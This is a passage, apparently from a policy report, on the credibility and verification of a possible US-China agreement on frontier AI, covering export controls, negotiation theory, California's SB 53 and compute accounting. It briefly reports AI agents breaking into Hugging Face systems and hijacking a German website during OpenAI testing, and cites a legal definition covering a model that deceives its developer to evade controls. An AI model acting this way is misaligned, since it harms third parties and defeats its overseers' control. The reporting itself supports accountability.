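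The two rulings offer some guidance on how such a company would fare. The California decision shows that officials risk a retaliation claim when they single out a critic and insult it while issuing an order. That risk would be much lower for a president who applied one published rule to every frontier firm to carry out an agreement with China. The Washington decision suggests that judges may defer to the government on national security, especially early in a case. But that case concerned whom the Pentagon buys from, which is very different from restricting what a company may sell to the public.

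### The request to pause cryptography research

In December the administration asked AI laboratories to pause work on the mathematics that protects encrypted data, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article reposted on the forum LessWrong (interstice, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in this area. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

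VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

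This doesn't prove that they refused, since a company might stop a secret project without telling anyone. In June, customers around the world could see within hours that Anthropic had complied, but in December even well-informed reporters in Washington and San Francisco could not tell what the laboratories had done.

The legal position was also different, because published accounts describe a request and mention no licence requirement or court order. The NSA has relied on voluntary cooperation before. In 1981 a study group of academics, set up after the agency raised concerns about open research, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the NSA their papers for review before publication. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that by 7 December 2026 the agency was considering tighter restrictions on the laboratories.

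Export controls would be an awkward way to restrict research inside an AI company. The June letter restricted work inside Anthropic only by barring its foreign employees from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They regained access to Mythos 5 when Lutnick exempted them on 26 June, and to Fable 5 when he withdrew the controls four days later. Under the letter, Anthropic could still keep both models, let its American employees use them, and train a more capable successor. A similar letter about cryptography might force a laboratory to take its foreign researchers off the project, which could slow the work considerably, but its American researchers could continue.

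VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is right, officials have intervened in releases more often than the public cases suggest. A training cap would require them to intervene much earlier, before a model exists. The cryptography request is the closest they are publicly known to have come to that, and it's not clear that it worked.

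## Whether a promise would be believed and would last

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and withdrew them eighteen days later. A president could lift restrictions promised to Beijing just as quickly, so Beijing would want to know how long any American promise would last. Washington would have a similar worry about Beijing, because no Chinese court or opposition party could object if Xi changed his mind. Putnam's two-level game helps explain when each side should believe the other.

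### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the two governments are negotiating over a pre-release hold and disagree only about its length. American labs are ahead, so they would lose more from a delay. Washington therefore wants a short hold and Beijing wants a long one.

In an example with invented numbers, the president acting alone could carry out a hold of up to 45 days, Congress would pass a statute for a hold of up to 30 days, and China would accept a hold of 20 to 90 days.

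| Situation | Longest hold the US would accept | Holds China would accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president acts alone | 45 days | 20 to 90 days | 20 to 45 days |
| Congress must approve | 30 days | 20 to 90 days | 20 to 30 days |
| Lobbyists win over Congress | 15 days | 20 to 90 days | None |
| China adds a trade concession | 25 days | 20 to 90 days | 20 to 25 days |

Negotiators who split the difference settle on about 32 days if the president acts alone and 25 if Congress has to approve the deal. The need for approval moves the deal a week towards the American position, although the president's own view has not changed, because he can truthfully say that Congress would reject anything longer than 30 days. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) shows the same effect on a line between two players' ideal outcomes. When one player's win-set (the deals that could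 win approval at home) shrinks, the remaining deals are the ones that player likes better.

The advantage disappears if the win-set shrinks too far. Once lobbyists have persuaded Congress to accept no more than 15 days, no deal is possible, even though the president and Xi would both be content with 30.

A concession on another subject can save the deal. If China promised to buy more American farm goods, senators from farming states, who had no strong views on AI, might vote for a hold of up to 25 days. Or the US might cut tariffs in return for a shorter hold. If that lowered China's minimum from 20 days to 12, the two sides could agree on anything from 12 to 15 days, even with Congress at its most reluctant.

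Putnam argues that the total value of such concessions to the other country matters less than whose votes they change. In the 1970s, Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaty approved. Offering the same projects to senators who already supported the treaty would have gained no votes.

Trades of this kind are realistic for AI because the two governments already negotiate about it alongside other subjects. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue among the results of the September summit, together with a reciprocal tariff cut covering $30 billion and the lease of two giant pandas. But each concession is another promise to keep, and a senator who had voted for an AI deal in return for farm exports would notice if China bought less than it had promised. In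 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing was meeting an earlier pledge to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

The example also assumes that both sides know each other's limits, which negotiators rarely do. Putnam found that officials at the 1978 Bonn summit were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. Negotiators also have a reason to mislead each other, since each gains by making his win-set look smaller than it is. Before Bonn, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to persuade the Germans that the president could not lift controls on American oil prices at once but could do so by 1981. An American negotiator would similarly want Beijing to believe that Congress would certainly pass a 30-day hold and certainly reject a 31-day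 one.

### Pleading tied hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator often gains bargaining power from a "manifest inability to make concessions". His example was an American official whose position Congress had fixed by law. He added that the tactic can produce a stalemate if the other side cannot move far enough.

American negotiators regularly invoke the need for Senate approval. During the Panama talks, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A binding emissions target might have needed the Senate's approval, so in the last hours of the Paris climate conference in December 2015, the United States insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, and almost 200 governments accepted the change.

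This argument is harder for a Chinese negotiator to make. If Xi told Trump that Chinese companies would never accept a hold of more than 30 days, Trump could cite Ant Group's cancelled share sale.

Domestic resistance strengthens a negotiator's position only if the other side can see that it is real. Beijing can read American bills, count votes and watch companies complain on television. Washington can't easily tell whether China's industry ministry has objected to a proposal or the negotiator has made the objection up. China may therefore face more domestic resistance than its negotiators can convincingly cite.

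### The domestic price of breaking one's word

The lack of opposition may also make a government's promises less believable. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home, known as an **audience cost**, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who accepts that risk shows the opponent that he is serious. He may also lock himself in, because backing down becomes worse for him than fighting.

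James Fearon argued that democratic leaders can create larger audience costs, the political penalties for backing down from a public commitment, because they can't control whether voters punish them. If this applies to AI agreements, an American president could make a more believable promise than Xi could. The president could announce a pre-release hold on television, which would make it embarrassing to abandon, while Xi could drop one without facing an election.

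The model deals with threats, though, not promises to regulate one's own companies. Abandoning a threat makes a leader's own country look weak, but breaking such a promise harms another country and may leave many people at home better off. An American president who ended a hold by saying that China was cheating, whether or not it was, might even gain votes.

Political scientists have also disputed the supposed democratic advantage. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that most authoritarian leaders answer to an audience of senior officials, who can punish a leader if three conditions hold:

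- They can coordinate against the leader without being caught and punished first.
- They think that backing down is worse than never having made the threat.
- Foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk.

Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, which he did not personally control. Nearly all of these officials kept their jobs. In Jessica Weeks's statistical tests on military disputes, democracies were no better at signalling resolve than most kinds of autocracy. They were better at it than some kinds, including personalist regimes, in which the leader controls the security services and fills high offices with people who depend on him.

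China has moved towards that exception. Communist Party elders forced out the party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, in 1987, and his successor two years later. Xi had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and has since purged several of the country's most senior generals. His colleagues may still be able to restrain him, but a foreign government probably couldn't rely on that. Under Weeks's third condition, a risk that outsiders can't see does not make a leader more credible.

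The Chinese public is another possible audience. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that Beijing can show resolve by allowing anti-foreign protests, because they are risky to permit and politically damaging to suppress. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let crowds besiege the US embassy in Beijing. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they prevented protests, which signalled to Washington that they wanted a settlement. Public protest over the length of a pre-release hold seems unlikely, but Xi could plausibly say that the public would object to American inspectors in a DeepSeek data centre.

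Survey experiments suggest that Chinese leaders face some public disapproval when they back down. Li and Chen (2021) found in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* that Chinese respondents disapprove when leaders back down from public commitments as well as from threats. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found the same for explicit threats of force, but their respondents approved of vague threats that came to nothing. A government that wants to avoid disapproval therefore has a reason to keep its language vague.

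Real crises offer less evidence of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders almost always left themselves a way out, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

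Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people expect a foreign leader to lose approval at home for backing down from a threat. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a story about a foreign leader who either threatened a US military base and then backed down, or made no threat. Respondents thought the empty threat would lower the leader's approval by 27 percentage points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference too small to be meaningful. So ordinary Americans don't seem to think a dictator loses less support than an elected leader by going back on his word. But the officials who would judge a Chinese promise know much more about China than the respondents knew about the story's unnamed "Country A".

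Snyder and Borghard's argument seems the most useful for AI. The statements that Washington and Beijing published in September commit them to exchanging views and opening a channel, and nobody could show that either leader had broken such a promise. If the two governments agreed on a hold of a fixed number of days, American voters might well punish a president who dropped it, but mainly because they wanted the tests. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing of models before release (cited in Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

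### How companies change what a government can accept

Public support did not decide what happened to the order Kahn was writing about. Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May 2026. The order would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke with the president between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due and said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

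Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Semafor reported that the order's opponents found allies among National Economic Council officials and the vice president's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order.

Trump signed a nearly identical text twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the main change shortened the government's access from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

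The scheme was voluntary and Congress had no vote on it, but the access period still shrank by two thirds after a handful of people objected. So even a president who acts without Congress has a limited win-set, and a few phone calls can change it. In the worked example, lobbyists could lower the president's own limit of 45 days as well as Congress's limit of 30.

The split among the companies could also help an agreement, since foreign negotiators may find silent allies in a divided country, as they did at Bonn. A company that already delays its models for testing would gain from a rule that made its rivals do the same. If Beijing proposed a hold that applied equally to every frontier firm, it might find more support at Anthropic than at Meta.

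Companies can also offer terms before a government imposes any. On 29 September Trump and a group of chief executives agreed on a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, writes that Zuckerberg drafted it after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi. The accord asks laboratories for four layers of safety controls but has no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord could make a later agreement easier, since the signatories have publicly accepted the principle of controls, but they could equally use it to argue that no binding rule is needed.

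The midterm elections of November 2026 probably widened the range of agreements that could win domestic approval in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Within days of the elections, the White House cancelled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia (Rowe 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). According to Broadband Breakfast, Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

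A Congress that favours testing might accept a hold of 45 days instead of 30. That would make a deal more likely, but it would also take away Trump's best excuse for refusing a longer hold. Members who support regulating OpenAI may not support an agreement with China. A treaty would need the votes of 67 senators, including many Republicans, and some Democrats may not want to give Trump a diplomatic success.

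Chinese companies have changed their government's position too, as they did when the Cyberspace Administration softened its 2023 rules on generative AI. The draft gave a company three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version dropped that deadline and added the exemption for AI that companies do not offer to the public, so the rules do not cover the internal models that an agreement on frontier AI would most need to cover.

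Beijing published both versions, so outsiders could see how much the rules had changed, but not which companies had asked for what or how hard the ministries had resisted. If the same companies persuaded Beijing to reject a 60-day hold, a Chinese negotiator would have no good way to prove that domestic pressure was a real constraint.

### Whether America can't comply and China won't

Several of the best-known cases do not fit the common view that the United States and China pose opposite risks. On that view, an American president means to keep a promise but Congress or the courts stop him (Putnam's "involuntary defection"), while Beijing could keep its promise but cheats when it benefits from cheating ("voluntary defection"). Some cases do fit, such as President Bush's failure to make Texas obey an international ruling in *Medellín*.

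President Barack Obama made the **Iran nuclear deal** in 2015 without Congress voting to approve it. Four months before negotiators finished it, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the deal in May 2018, although neither Congress nor a court had forced him to and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

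The United States has left the **Paris Agreement** on climate change twice. President Obama joined in 2016 on his own authority, Trump announced the first exit in 2017, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump started a second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025. The agreement lets any member withdraw on a year's notice, so neither exit broke it. But that would have been little reassurance to a country that had changed its energy policy because it expected lasting American cooperation.

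Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. The order had required reports from AI developers. Biden had not promised those reports to any foreign government, but if he had, the promise would have ended with the order.

In each of these cases a president chose to leave, so any defection was voluntary. Domestic constraints still played a part, because Obama could not have won 67 Senate votes for either agreement. He instead used forms that did not need those votes, which a successor could cancel just as easily. The American weakness here is that a new president may not want to keep a predecessor's promises.

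China's best-known promise in a related field was the September 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage. Xi and Obama agreed at the White House that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The US government had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in 2014 and was preparing sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.

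The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the criminal charges and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may have caused much of it. By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken its promise. That December prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from dozens of technology companies and said they had worked with a branch of China's Ministry of State Security.

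This looks mostly like voluntary defection. Beijing held back while it feared sanctions, and it had less to lose once the trade war began. However, the state also used private contractors, some of whom hacked companies for their own profit, and the word "knowingly" made it easy for Beijing to deny responsibility for them. The illegal production of CFC-11, by contrast, was probably involuntary defection.

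| Commitment | What went wrong | Could the government have complied? |
|---|---|---|
| Consular rights (US) | Texas refused to reconsider a conviction | The president could not, without a statute |
| Iran nuclear deal (US) | A new president left | Yes |
| Paris Agreement (US) | The same president left twice, legally | Yes |
| Biden's AI reporting rule (US, domestic only) | A new president rescinded it | Yes |
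| Cyber-espionage pledge (China) | Hacking resumed after a lull | Mostly; its control over contractors is unclear |
| CFC-11 ban (China) | Factories went on producing the gas | Only with much better monitoring |

These few cases can't establish how often each country defects, and most became famous because something went wrong. But they do show that each country can fail in more than one way.

### Making a promise last

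An American promise would last longer if Congress wrote it into law, though involving Congress narrows the range of possible deals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American companies release ten frontier models a year. If an executive order imposed a 40-day hold on each model from January 2027 and ended when a new president took office two years later, government testers would have had 800 days with new models. A statute that imposed a 25-day hold and survived for eight years would give them 2,000 days.

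Beijing might therefore do better to accept the shorter hold and insist on a vote in Congress. It would choose differently if it thought the next two years were the dangerous ones, which is not unreasonable given how fast AI is improving.

A treaty alone would offer less protection, because presidents have left treaties that the Senate had approved. In 2019, Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a class of American and Russian missiles. But if Congress had also passed a law to implement an AI treaty, OpenAI and Google would have to keep obeying that law until Congress repealed it.

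China has no law that its leader cannot set aside. Xi faces no scheduled handover to a rival party, so a Chinese promise might outlast several American presidents if he continued to support it. If he stopped, officials could enforce it less. The 2015 pledge suggests that outside pressure can substitute for domestic constraints, at least for a time. China's restraint lasted longest when Washington had a specific penalty ready and the rest of the relationship was worth protecting.

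Putnam, citing work by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, notes that governments are much less tempted to cheat when they expect to deal with each other again. Washington and Beijing already extend their trade truce for short periods, most recently two months, so either can respond to a breach by declining to renew it. A pre-release hold would suit the same arrangement. If Chinese companies stopped holding their models before release, American companies could stop too, and neither country would have lost more than a few weeks.

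A training cap would be harder to protect by threatening retaliation. A company that secretly trained a model above the limit would still have the model after the other country retaliated, and could use it to build the next one. The retaliation would have to outweigh that advantage, or inspectors would have to find the training run before it finished.

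## Whether each side could see that the other's firms comply

A government can retaliate for a breach only if it notices one. The record up to December 2026 supports only part of a common objection to an AI deal with China, which is that American companies would have to comply publicly while Chinese companies could cheat in secret.

A government's rule, its officials' enforcement, and the companies' behavior are often not all visible to an observer. In June, customers everywhere could see that Anthropic had switched off Fable 5, but the letter that led to this stayed private until Bloomberg published it four days later. Anyone can read the standard that Chinese chatbots have to meet, but outsiders don't learn which ones failed.

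### What outsiders can learn about American companies

Chinese officials can learn a lot about American AI companies from public documents. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon led to a public judgment that records the government's threats and concessions. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If the case continues, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents, and some may become public.

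**Congress** can question officials in public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. But members of Congress sometimes know little beyond what is public. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) six days after the controls began, House members relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe the controls, and thought the order covered one model when it covered two.

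**Securities filings** are most useful for tracking money. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta report what they spend on equipment and buildings, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power they are adding. Listed companies must also disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That rule covers attacks on the company, so it would not normally apply if the company's own model attacked somebody else.

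According to KQED, Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the July break-in to its systems, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes six more cases that OpenAI later disclosed. Reuters reporters found another, linking OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

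OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. According to Mission Local, members of Congress asked the company for important records and got little. Beijing could therefore have learned in some detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings.

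### California's SB 53

The most systematic source of information about US firms is a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

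SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| What a large developer must provide | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| A report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments | Anyone, apart from redactions |
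| Summaries of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | State emergency officials who need to know |
| Notice of a critical safety incident, within 15 days | State officials, who may forward it to the federal government |

SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect them if they go to a newspaper or a foreign government.

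The published documents have already revealed one possible breach. In May OpenAI published a framework promising to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers in the reports on OpenAI's later models. OpenAI said it was confident it was complying. It had assessed the models under a different framework, which Midas says does not cover loss of control.

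Midas needed no access to the company to make this comparison, and China's embassy could have done the same. Enforcement is harder to observe. Fortune (2026) reported that when a watchdog made an earlier allegation in February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

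Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and California will not publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027 at the earliest. The public does not know how many reports companies have filed, if any. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A state official told the same hearing that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known incident of the year, "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why that view was at least arguable. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test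 designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

Even a mandatory report could contain only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena would want to know much more, including how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. The Chinese government would probably ask the same questions. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

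SB 53 could still help with an incident notice, because it expressly lets California forward incident reports to Washington. But that permission does not expressly include the summaries of internal risks, which may hold the most useful information about unreleased models. Those are the models Beijing can learn least about by other means.

### How secrecy in Washington weakens the contrast

The federal government was less open than California in 2026. It does not publish "is informed" letters, according to Just Security. A lawsuit seeking records about its unpublished August framework has produced 132 pages that reveal very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It is not even clear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

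Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who makes decisions. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the centre told Chinese officials that a model had passed its tests, they could reasonably ask whether the White House had influenced the result.

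Beijing, by contrast, published its order to undo the Manus takeover and its October requirement to register AI exports. Its instructions on buying Nvidia chips and its travel limits for AI researchers became public mainly through the press. Both governments publish some measures and hide others, but American secrets tend to come out sooner because American companies, courts and journalists are freer to reveal them.

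### What Beijing and Chinese companies publish

The CAC's public registry lists registered generative AI services. Each entry gives the name of the model or service, the company behind it, its province and the filing date. Apps that use a registered model must display its name and filing number, so a foreign observer can check whether a chatbot offered in China has gone through registration.

The registry does not include the results of a company's safety tests, the questions officials asked or the computing power used in training. It also leaves out rejected applications, so an observer can't tell whether the CAC turns away many unsafe models or almost none. Services offered only to foreign customers and models used only within a company don't appear either.

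**Listing documents** reveal more about firms' finances. To list in Hong Kong, Zhipu had to publish a prospectus that named its major shareholders. The company reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue. Roughly 70 percent of that spending went on computing services.

An analyst can use that spending to estimate a rough ceiling on the computing Zhipu bought. Seventy percent of 2.2 billion yuan is about $210 million. If Zhipu paid $2 an hour for each advanced chip, and each chip performed 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, the company could have bought about 1.5 × 10^26 operations that year for all its experiments and training runs together. The assumed price and speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the estimate suggests that Zhipu probably did not train a single model with much more than 10^26 operations on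 the computing it paid for. The estimate is almost no help in checking compliance with a cap of 10^24 operations, because the company could have broken that cap many times on this budget.

Alibaba must file annual reports in the United States because it is listed in New York, but investors cannot read comparable accounts for DeepSeek, which is unlisted.

Safety documents from Chinese companies are harder to use. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models could do. Zhipu had already signed similar commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the only Chinese company to do so there. Singer notes that the Seoul text focuses on danger levels at which a company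 must act, while the Chinese text puts more emphasis on data security and open-source projects.

Outsiders learn little from a company's promise to be open until it publishes something. By the end of 2025, none of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had published a risk framework comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety test results, but these mainly measured whether the model answered harmful requests. Without a published framework, nobody can check DeepSeek's conduct against one, as Midas did with OpenAI's.

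### Secrecy and counter-espionage law

Chinese law makes it risky to look for information the authorities have not published. Since July 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered other documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets, and it does not define that phrase. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. An official might put almost any unpublished fact about a frontier model into one of these categories.

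Foreign researchers have reason to be careful. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. Two years later the firm said all five were free. An engineer at Alibaba who told an American official about a hidden training run would take a much greater risk than these employees did.

China's Data Security Law also bars companies in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An American inspector would therefore need Beijing's permission to take away a data centre's records, even if the company was happy to provide them.

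American law also limits what people can tell the other side. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. An OpenAI employee who sent Beijing proof of an illegal training run could face a similar charge. But the employee could give the same evidence to a journalist or a senator at far less risk, and Beijing could then read about it.

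China has opened records to American inspectors under pressure before. For years Beijing refused to let American regulators inspect the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could be removed from American stock exchanges, and in August 2022 China agreed to inspections. More than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing files from two accounting firms, one of which audited Alibaba. They found serious faults in most of the audits they examined.

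This is an encouraging precedent for access to private companies' records. But Beijing did not have to admit the inspectors to the mainland because the audit files could be moved to Hong Kong, which isn't possible with a data centre.

### Open weights and technical papers

Outsiders can examine many Chinese models more closely than the leading American ones. When a company publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can run the model on its own computers, remove its filters and test it for as long as it likes. The company can't detect the testing or change the model partway through. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in September 2025 and found that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent.

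Chinese government testers cannot download Claude or the latest GPT model. They can only buy access, if the company will sell it, and their questions pass through the company's servers. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training details in 2023, and other developers of closed models have mostly done the same since.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, shows how useful published details could be for a training cap. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, a word or piece of a word, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

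6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The report also puts the chip time at about 2.8 million hours. Together with the operation count, that implies a believable speed for the Nvidia H800 chips DeepSeek said it used, so the two figures support each other. Anyone reading the report could conclude that V3 would have exceeded a cap of 10^24 operations but not one of 10^25.

The method has a weakness, since half of it depends on what the company reports. Outsiders can count V3's parameters in the published weights, but they cannot reliably tell from the weights how many tokens DeepSeek used. A company that wanted to hide a breach could report half the true number of tokens and adjust its reported chip hours to match. The calculation also does not cover failed runs or models that stay inside the company. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, and Beijing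 has considered restricting the release of others.

### What is visible for each sample commitment

The table gives the likely position if both governments adopted the sample commitments without any new inspections.

| Commitment | Country | Rule | Enforcement | Company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | US | Visible in a statute or regulation; hidden in a private letter | Partly visible, through lawsuits and hearings | Visible if a victim, reporter or employee reveals it |
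| Incident notice | China | Visible if Beijing extends its published reporting rules | Visible only when news of a penalty gets out | Mostly hidden, unless the victim is abroad |
| Pre-release hold | US | Hidden under the present framework | Visible when a launch slips or a model disappears | Release date visible; government testing mostly hidden |
| Pre-release hold | China | Visible if added to the registration rules | Approvals visible; refusals hidden | Release date visible; anyone can test open weights afterwards |
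| Training cap | US | Visible, because it would need a statute | Partly visible, through the courts | Mostly hidden before release |
| Training cap | China | Visible only if Beijing publishes it | Mostly hidden | Hidden for internal models; partly visible for open ones |

The claim that China would be less transparent is strongest for enforcement, because a dispute between the US government and a large American company would be hard to keep quiet, while the Chinese government can settle one in a private meeting. The claim is weaker for the companies' own conduct, because neither country's companies have to show outsiders what they are training, and American companies reveal less than Chinese ones about many of the models they release.

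A pre-release hold is hard to verify because outsiders can see the day a model comes out but not the day testers received it. For open weights, the governments could largely solve this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files. DeepSeek would send Washington the fingerprint at the start of the thirty days. When it published the weights, American officials could compute the fingerprint again and confirm that DeepSeek had finished this exact model a month earlier. Beijing could not check a closed American model this way because it would not have the files.

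### Checks that do not rely on the other government's word

Inspectors would not have to trust the CAC or the Commerce Department if they could check the computers directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that inspectors have to confirm both that a company is using its declared computers as it says and that nobody has a large hidden supply of chips.

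**Counting chips** is the simplest check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and one model can be trained across many small sites. Smuggling and undeclared chips made before the count began would undermine it.

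Counting chips does not show what they are doing. Inspectors could check this with **compute accounting**, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator can explain. In an invented example, a data centre's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors confirm how the company used 6.9 million of them. At the speed assumed for Zhipu, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours would allow about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half of a 10^24 cap. But three such data centres could exceed the cap by combining their unexplained hours.

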